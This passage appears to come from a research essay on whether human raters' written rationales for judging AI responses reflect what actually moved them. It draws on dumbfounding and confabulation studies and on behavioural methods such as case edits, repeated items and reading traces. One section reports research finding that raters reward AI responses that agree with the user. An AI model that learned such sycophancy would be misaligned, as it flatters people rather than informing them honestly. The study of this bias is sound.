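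McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, measured dumbfounding by two signs rather than counting everyone who kept a verdict. The signs were admitting to having no reason and relying on a bare declaration such as "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". In their computer task, participants read a story and a series of rebuttals, then had to say how there could be anything wrong with the behavior. They could answer that nothing was wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. In the last two studies, 20% and 16% said they couldn't think of a reason. Counting bare declarations as well raised these figures to 32% and 24%.

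In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, the same team (McHugh, McGann and colleagues) then challenged the estimate of one in 53, arguing that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it led to the verdict. In their example, John suggests a swim and Pat says no because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway. Pat agrees ("Yeah exactly!"), although he had already decided not to go before hearing this reason.

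They therefore repeated the Julie and Mark test in three studies and compared two ways of deciding who had a reason. Royzman's method excludes anyone who doubts that the act was harmless or thinks that breaking a norm is wrong in itself. The new method excludes them only if they also mentioned harm or a norm when asked to explain their verdict in their own words.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
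|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 111 | 502 |
| Said they had no reason | 20 | 21 | 88 |
| Said so, among those left by Royzman's method | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Said so, among those left by the new method | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |

The people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behavior provide a check on Royzman's method. Of the 183 such people across the three studies, 98 had endorsed a belief that the method treats as a reason to condemn the behavior. Only 11 of the 183 had both endorsed such a belief and written about it.

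This is a reason for caution with the agree-or-disagree items suggested for the dementia case, because a rater may agree that "a lie damages the father even if he never finds out" and yet give that damage no weight in the verdict.

The new method also has a weakness, because it assumes that people can write down what moved them, which is the point in dispute. In the second and third studies, McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people apply a harm principle consistently, by asking about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. Only one of the 111 people in the second study condemned all three. But that test is too strict, because someone can count risk against an act without thinking that risk always makes an act wrong, and can think that boxers accept the danger for a good enough purpose.

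Dumbfounding seems to be real but much less common than 68%. After reading rebuttals, about one person in six admits on a form to having no reason. Some of them may say so just to avoid work, because anyone who claims to have a valid reason must then type it. Other people may have no reason but be too embarrassed to admit it.

#### Other countries and other dilemmas

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, used the same task with 42 students in China, 181 Indian graduates and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The table shows how many in each sample said that the behavior was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason:

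| Behavior | China | India | Mainly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug to save one's wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five people | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Sibling incest | 17% | 18% | |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 31% | 24% | |
| Eating the family's dead dog | | | 16% |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | | | 9% |

The bridge case is the most relevant to AI behavior. It breaks no sexual or food taboo, and there are obvious arguments on both sides, yet about a fifth to a quarter of participants condemned the act without being able to give a reason. The samples were highly educated and don't represent their countries. Participants also weren't asked whether they believed the stories, so some who said they had no reason may have doubted the facts without saying so.

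McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, often without discussing why. Taboos get little discussion. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. Raters may be in a similar position when they judge AI behavior they have never had to argue about.

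McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, report that keeping people's minds busy can make them less likely to give reasons. A rater may therefore leave the rationale box nearly empty because they were distracted, not because of anything in the case.

### Principles that people follow but can't state

None of the research on Julie and Mark establishes what caused people's verdicts. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one respect. They first found which differences changed people's verdicts, then checked whether people could name those differences.

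In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people farther along the track. The researchers compared Evan's case with three others:

- **Action:** Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would prevent it. People judge harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by failing to act.
- **Contact:** Frank pushes the man off the bridge himself. People judge harm as worse when it involves touching the victim.
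- **Intention:** Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track. As a side effect, this drops a man into its path. People judge harm as worse when it is the means to a goal than when it is a side effect.

Each of these principles had six pairs of dilemmas. On average, the 332 participants rated the two dilemmas in each of the 18 pairs in the predicted order, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 pairs.

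Participants then saw some of the pairs they had judged differently, side by side, and explained why. Coders counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any real difference between the two cases that could account for the verdicts. They coded 526 explanations, some of which fell into more than one category:

| Explanation | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
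| Gave a reason that didn't fit the verdicts | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Unsure how to explain | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Now saw no moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a slip or assumed extra facts | 10% | 32% | 29% |

People could therefore state the action principle about two and a half times as often as the intention principle, although both had influenced their verdicts. The principle they had to state changed between comparisons, but Evan's case appears in all three, so the case itself can't have been especially hard to explain.

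The gap may partly reflect chance. Most of the intention pairs produced only small differences in ratings, so some people may have rated one case lower by accident and been right to call it a slip. Cushman and colleagues reran their analysis to allow for the size of these differences, and the three principles still differed significantly. The high figure for action shows that people could state that principle, but they may have worked it out only when they saw the two cases together, rather than having it in mind when they judged.

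Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, found a similar gap among about 5,000 website visitors. In two of their dilemmas, a man throws a switch that turns a train away from five people, and the train hits one person instead. The act was called permissible by 72% of people when hitting that person was only a side effect, and by 56% when it was the means of saving the five. Most people who had to justify their verdicts on such pairs gave reasons that couldn't account for those verdicts.

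In the dementia case, a shift of 16 percentage points would be about three of the 20 raters. A consideration that hardly anyone can state could therefore change a 15 to 5 split into the 12 to 8 split that the developer sees.

### How this distorts the codes

These studies point to several ways in which a developer could code every rationale correctly and still misidentify the source of a split.

A rater who disbelieves a stipulated fact without saying so looks like a rater with different values. If the form stipulates that the father has always been calm, a rater who still expects him to be frantic may object but write only "He deserves the truth", because the form seemed to rule out the real worry. In Royzman's third study, 60% of students couldn't believe that the siblings' relationship would be unaffected, and 68% couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences.

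The closing question about what would really happen should identify many of these cases. Stanley's drunk driver suggests also asking, "Could this have gone badly?" A rater can believe that the father has always been calm and still think that his daughter is taking a reckless chance each time.

Even a statement of values that seems firm may rest on a prediction. Royzman and colleagues asked students why they thought breaking a norm is wrong even when it causes no harm, and about 71% appealed to bad consequences for people in general. A rater who writes that honesty is owed "regardless" may likewise worry that relatives and doctors will stop telling old people the truth. The developer can find out by asking the rater to explain further. In Royzman's interviews, all six students who began with bare declarations such as "It's immoral" could say more when asked.

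The opposite mistake is also possible. When Cushman's participants couldn't explain a verdict, many said they had clicked the wrong button or assumed facts that weren't in the story. A coder would label the first a task error and the second a factual dispute. The developer might then redesign the form or look for evidence about dementia, even though the raters had been responding to a moral distinction they couldn't put into words.

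Other considerations go missing from the codes almost entirely. Suppose six of the eight objectors react to the fact that the assistant deceives the father *in order to* calm him. They would have accepted a message that changed the subject and merely left him with a false belief. If they can state this distinction as often as people could state the intention principle, about two of the six will write it down. Now suppose that the six react to something as easy to state as the action principle. About five will write it down. If none of the 12 accepters mentions either consideration, the results look like this:

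| What moved six objectors | Objectors who write it | Accepters who write it | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something hard to state | 2 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 0.15 |
| Something easy to state | 5 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 0.004 |

The developer would dismiss the first code as noise and treat the second as the probable source of the split, even though both considerations had changed the same number of verdicts. Real raters would probably do worse than these figures, because they usually see one case at a time, with nothing to compare it to.

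### Do reasons matter if they come afterward?

A defender of written rationales could accept all of this and reply that a *post-hoc rationale*, which a rater writes after giving a verdict, still shows which justification the rater endorses. A developer writing rules for an assistant that millions of people use needs justifications those people can accept.

Cushman's results on physical contact support this defense. People often recognized that touching the victim had made the difference to their verdict, but they were reluctant to say that it *should* matter. In the dementia case, a developer might discover that some objectors were reacting to the message's cold tone. The tone would explain their verdicts, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about deceiving third parties, and the objectors would probably say so.

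But the same results show that people can write down a reason without endorsing it. Someone who says "I suppose it's because he pushed him" is explaining a verdict without defending it. A rater who writes "It sounded cold" may be doing the same, and the developer can't tell without asking the rater whether coldness ought to matter. A missing reason is just as hard to interpret, because Royzman's students withdrew reasons they still believed.

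A rater may sincerely endorse a principle but apply it only to the case at hand. For example, a rater who writes that any lie harms the person who hears it may see no problem with an assistant helping to plan a surprise party. Stanley and colleagues cite research in which people appealed to whichever moral principle suited their politics. But they also cite studies in which people's agreement with a principle predicted their verdicts across a range of dilemmas, and in which reminding people of a principle they accepted changed many of their verdicts. So endorsed reasons are connected to verdicts, but too loosely for a developer to infer one from the other.

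A reason that a rater thinks of after making a judgment is still good enough for drafting and explaining a principle. For example, "his daughter knows him best" can point the developer to a consideration that the principle left out, even if the rater thought of it a minute after accepting the message. The developer can also give the arguments on each side to a group deliberating about the principle, and answer them when publishing it. The developer should still confirm that raters stand by their reasons before describing them as the raters' views.

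The defense fails when the developer wants to know how many objectors a new wording would win over. If the six who wrote "any lie damages him" found that argument only after they had objected, they may keep objecting even if it no longer applies. Most of the Virginia students similarly kept condemning Julie and Mark after the interviewer had answered their arguments.

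## How can a stated reason be checked against what raters do?

If the six objectors who wrote "any lie damages him" objected for that reason, most of them should accept a message that contains no lie. A developer can test this by writing such a message and asking them again. Testing a reworded principle on a new group shows what influences raters in general, but asking the same people again lets the developer compare each person's stated reason with what that person does.

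| Check | What the developer does | What would count against the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the case | Removes what the rater objected to and asks again | The rater still objects |
| Predict other verdicts | Works out from the reason how the rater should judge other cases | The predictions are no better than guesses made without the reason |
| Repeat the case | Shows the same case again later | The verdict stays the same but the reason changes |
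| Record reading | Tracks which words the rater looks at | The rater never looked at the words the reason depends on |

### Taking out the lie

Suppose the developer changes the message to "Mom's not here right now, Dad. I'll come by at six and we'll have dinner." The new message is true but evasive. A week later, the eight objectors judge it along with other cases. Five of the six who wrote "any lie damages him" accept the new message, and so does one of the two who wrote that honesty is owed regardless.

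This suggests that the lie mattered to most of the six. People sometimes judge the same case differently on different days, but that is unlikely to explain so many changes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing between kidney patients departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. Two answers from someone who does so 20% of the time will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If each of the six had that chance of changing, at least five would change only about 1.5% of the time.

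Whether the written reasons were accurate is much less clear. If they were, raters who wrote about lies should change their verdicts more often than the other objectors. Five of the six who wrote about lies did change, compared with one of the two others, but this difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.46). With only two raters in the comparison group, the difference would have been significant at the usual 0.05 level only if all six had changed and neither of the others had (p = 0.04). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed, the developer would need about 80 objectors, split between the two groups in the same proportions, which means starting with about 200 raters.

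An edit that removes what both groups object to won't separate them, even with 200 raters. A true message, for example, may satisfy both raters who think the father is owed honesty and raters who think lies damage him. The developer needs an edit that affects only one of these reasons. Suppose the edit adds that the father, before he fell ill, asked his daughter to tell him comforting stories if he ever forgot that his wife had died. He has given up his claim to honesty, but a lie would damage him as much as before. Raters who objected because he was owed honesty should now accept the original message, while those who objected because lies damage him should still reject it.

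The evasive message also differs from the original in other ways, such as the promise of a visit, which may have led some raters to accept it. To check, the developer can show a version that keeps both the lie and the visit: "Mom's out shopping, Dad. I'll come by at six and we'll have dinner." If raters accept this version as readily as the evasive one, removing the lie made no difference.

The one rater of the six who still objects may also have given an accurate reason. The codebook defines "any lie damages him" as the view that being deceived damages the father in itself, and the evasive message still leaves him believing that his wife is alive. By that definition, this rater is consistent, and the five who changed seem to mind false statements more than false beliefs. The developer should decide what each reason predicts before seeing the new verdicts.

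Some raters may also accept the edited message because they remember what they wrote and want to seem consistent. Writing a reason might make that reason matter more to them, since people who were tricked into explaining a choice they never made often made that choice later. An edited case therefore shows whether a reason affects a rater's verdicts now, which is enough to predict how the rater will respond to new wording, but it can't show that the reason produced the first verdict.

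### Predicting other verdicts

A rater who thinks any lie damages the person who hears it should also object when an assistant writes a cover story for a surprise party or a note praising an ugly sweater. The developer could write ten cases, half with lies that seem harmless and half with no lies, and ask the raters to judge them. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts would then predict each rater's from the original rationale.

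Predictions based on a rater's rationale need to be compared with a baseline. If nearly everyone objects to deceiving an uncle about a will, correctly predicting that one rater will object proves little. The developer can form a baseline by guessing each verdict from what other raters thought of the case and how often this rater objects in general. If those guesses and the predictions are both right on seven cases out of ten, the rationale hasn't made the predictions more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses for the same reason. OpenAI tested its participants' criteria on new responses to the same requests, so its test didn't show whether a person's reason carries over to different cases.

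A reason that leads to a wrong prediction may be imprecise rather than false. A rater who objects to lying but accepts a lie told to set up a surprise party may explain that they meant only lies to people who can never find out the truth. The developer can test this more precise reason on further cases. But if the rater has to revise the reason after every case, they aren't using it to reach their verdicts.

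A rater's consistency also limits how accurately their answers can be predicted. If a rater gives their usual verdict 80% of the time, even a rule that always predicts that verdict will match only 80% of their answers. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on people's past choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were unstable.

### Repeating the case

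To find out how consistent people were, Keswani and colleagues had 404 participants choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as number of dependents and time spent waiting. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. The dementia case has strong considerations on both sides, so its raters may well change their verdicts at a rate near the top of the range.

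Raters who recognize a repeated case may repeat their first answer. To prevent this, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) swapped the patients' positions on the screen and changed the order of their features. A written scenario is harder to disguise because rewording it may change the verdict. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, and the annotator gave one a harm score of 100 and the other 0. Changing the names in the dementia case and putting many other cases between the two showings would be safer than rewording it.

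Repeating a case is more useful if the rater is asked for a reason again. Suppose a rater objects both times, but writes the first time that a lie damages the father and the second time that he will be frantic by evening. The verdict probably doesn't depend on either reason alone. The rater may hold both and mention whichever comes to mind, or may have objected for some other reason and composed a new defense each time. Showing the rater one version of the case in which the father stays calm and another in which the message is true would help distinguish these possibilities.

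If the verdict changes, the rater may have reconsidered or just been tired. Keswani and colleagues found signs of both kinds of change. Some participants seemed to settle on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied in ways that looked random.

Some ratings appear to have no real preference behind them. In the PRISM data, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If a developer had asked for rationales, the annotator would probably have given one for each score.

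Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also advise 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is practical for annotators who judge hundreds of items. A rater who judges 50 cases would see only three or four repeats at these rates, too few to tell whether that person is reliable. The developer could still combine the repeats from all raters to estimate how many verdicts change by chance.

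#### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping inconsistent raters can change a dataset's results. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful requests to an AI are. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so removing the others makes the group stricter.

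However, this analysis measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied among different requests on one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of requests. It didn't repeat requests. Someone who carefully scores mild privacy requests differently from serious ones may therefore count as less consistent than someone who gives them all the same score. Similarly, a rater who accepts the dementia message and objects to the lie about the will could look inconsistent on "lies to relatives" while following a clear rule.

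The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. In simulations with panels of five, drawing raters only from the more consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. A developer would need to compare these counts with the result for a random half, which would probably have changed some close verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters improves the models trained on the data.

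Consistency doesn't make a reason accurate either. A shopper who chose the right-most stockings because of their position might praise the weave every time.

### Recording what raters read

A record of what raters looked at can sometimes rule out a stated reason. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called PreferRead by blurring on-screen text so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people picked the more helpful of two AI responses for each of 1,000 items.

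The raters often chose before reading everything. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. In 54% of trials they went back to text they had already read, most often in the response they ended up choosing. If a rater criticizes the end of a response without having uncovered it, the criticism can't be based on reading that passage. But a rater who did read the passage may still have chosen for another reason.

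In the dementia case, a reading record could help identify task errors. A rater who spent no time on the word "late" in "late wife" probably skipped it, though the evidence is weak because people normally pass over many short words. A whole sentence, such as "She died in March", would be a better test.

People who re-read something also agreed more often, while those who went back and forth between the two responses agreed less often. De Langis and colleagues suggest that going back and forth reflects indecision. A developer could use this pattern to look for raters who found the dementia case close, but it wouldn't show which considerations they were torn between.

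The PreferRead "rationales" are of little use for checking stated reasons against behavior, because annotators only picked from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other". The task was to choose the more helpful response, so the first option just repeats the question. The link between these rationales and agreement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). A study that combined reading records with free-text reasons would be more useful to a developer.

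### Learning a rater's rule without asking

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes doing without rationales. It uses Annotator Policy Models to try to infer each rater's rule from the rater's safety labels alone.

The researchers had a language model list safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a dataset of AI responses with safety labels. They removed near-duplicates and merged related items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. Software then marked the concepts present in each text, usually about ten.

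They fitted two kinds of model to each rater's labels. One is a logistic model:

P(unsafe) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₄₈₃*c*₄₈₃)

Each *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, each *w* is the weight this rater seems to give the concept, and σ turns the total into a probability. Because *b* is normally negative and the weights can't be, the model treats a text as safe unless enough suspect concepts are present. The other kind of model is a list of rules, and a text is unsafe if it meets any of them. For example, one rule might cover texts that involve explosives, and another might cover texts that involve both drug acquisition and negotiation.

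The restriction to non-negative weights makes sense for finding dangerous content, but it works poorly for moral cases. In the dementia case, eight of the 12 raters who accepted the message wrote that the truth would bring fresh grief. That reason counts in favor of the message, but this model can't represent a concept that makes a response more acceptable unless a developer allows negative weights.

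The researchers report accuracy above 80% on labels from language models. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the logistic models passed 80% for three of the five language models tested and reached 73% and 76% for the other two. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the logistic models reached 74% to 79%. The either-or rules were about as accurate overall on that dataset but identified only 48% to 62% of the texts that the language models had labeled unsafe.

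They then ran an automated version of the case-editing check. A language model rewrote unsafe texts to remove the concepts that an annotator's policy model relied on, and the annotator, also a language model, judged the new versions. The policy model and the annotator agreed on most of the edited texts. But some edits were poor tests. One turned a guide to shipping a bomb into a guide to shipping a gift, which almost anyone would consider safer. Others just added a note that the text was fictional.

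#### Human raters

For human raters, the researchers used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 AI conversations. They made a new list of concepts for it, including AI actions such as asking a follow-up question. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

Some raters apparently misread the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the AI's response. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these objections to unclear policy, since the instructions didn't settle whether such responses were safe.

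Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the AI replied kindly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated raters objected to a response that could pass for medical advice (tea for a cough), but less educated raters did not. Each example comes from a single conversation, so these differences are better treated as ideas to test than as facts about the groups.

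The models show what people object to, but not why. A person who objects when the AI changes the subject may have misunderstood the policy, or may understand it and think it is wrong. The labels would be the same in both cases, but the remedies would differ. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest collecting explanations in future work.

#### The case against asking for reasons

The researchers give three reasons for not relying on explanations. Writing them takes time and money, people often can't report what moved them, and free text is hard to compare between raters. The evidence on confabulation and dumbfounding supports the second reason. Coding makes the explanations easier to compare, but it takes more time and money.

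Their own method needs many labels from each rater (the DICES raters each supplied 350), so a developer who has one verdict from each of 20 people on the dementia message can't fit a model to any of them. The method also can't detect a consideration that isn't on its list of concepts. If nobody thinks to include "his daughter knows him best", collecting more labels won't reveal it, though a single rater could mention it in a written rationale. The researchers suggest letting raters propose concepts, which would amount to asking them for part of a rationale.

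### Predictors that raters don't mention

Another method doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each pair of responses by a few of the ways pairs in the dataset tend to differ. They allowed 32 of these features per dataset, with about four active in any pair. A language model then described each feature, and a statistical model estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for response length.

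Applied to seven datasets, the method found some preferences that a developer might not have thought to look for. For example, users of LMArena, a public site for comparing AI models, were much less likely to prefer a response that refused a request. The features can also show how individuals differ. In the Community Alignment dataset, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

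Movva and colleagues then compared their features with 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment annotators. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. This suggests that raters often write about real differences between the responses, but it doesn't show that those differences decided their choices.

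Rationales can also correct a misreading of a feature's effect. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Someone who saw only the number might instead conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, even though 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Annotators' own explanations could confirm that sustainability was irrelevant, for instance if many of them wrote that they had asked about something else.

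#### Agreement with the user

Things that raters hardly ever write down may also influence their choices. For example, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted human preferences 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

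By contrast, the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference hardly ever mentioned anything sycophantic. Raters may not notice this influence, or may not want to admit to it. But the two findings come from different datasets with different instructions, and the justifications may also be accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that raters preferred validating responses only slightly on average, and often most strongly where agreeing with the user was appropriate. In those cases, a rater could prefer the validating response because it is correct, and say so.

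A developer can test for an unmentioned influence by changing something that raters didn't write about. For example, half of a new group of raters could see the daughter add "I think white lies are fine", while the other half see "I usually hate white lies". Both halves would see the same message from the assistant. If the first half accept it more often and hardly anyone mentions the daughter's opinion, the developer has found an influence that raters left out of their rationales.

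### Using each method to check the other

| | Written rationales | Behavioral models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Writing and coding time for every rationale | Low if the verdicts already exist; high if raters must judge hundreds of cases |
| Data needed | One reason from a few raters can suggest a hypothesis | Many verdicts, and many from each person to learn individual rules |
| New kinds of case | Raters can explain a case unlike any before it | Predictions are unreliable when cases differ from those already judged |
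| Unforeseen considerations | Anything a rater notices and can put into words | Nothing outside a fixed list; learned features can reveal surprises if the responses differ on them |

Suppose the 20 raters each judge 60 messages, some true and some false, to third parties with and without dementia. The developer uses the rationales to choose concepts for a behavioral model, such as "contains a false statement", "the person can't check it" and "the truth would cause grief". Sixty verdicts per rater are enough to estimate weights for only a handful of concepts, so it helps to know which ones raters care about.

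The developer can then fit the model to 40 of each rater's verdicts and try to predict the other 20. If the presence of a false statement strongly predicts the six objectors' verdicts, their written reason has some support. If their objections depend on whether the person has dementia, and the presence of a lie makes little difference, "any lie damages him" was probably wrong or incomplete. The developer can test this by showing the objectors the same lie told to a healthy father.

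A model can be wrong too, especially when two features usually appear together. If most of the false messages are also cold in tone, the model can't separate the effects of falsehood and tone on the ratings. A rater who writes "It sounded cold" gives the developer a reason to test messages that are false but warm, and others that are true but cold.
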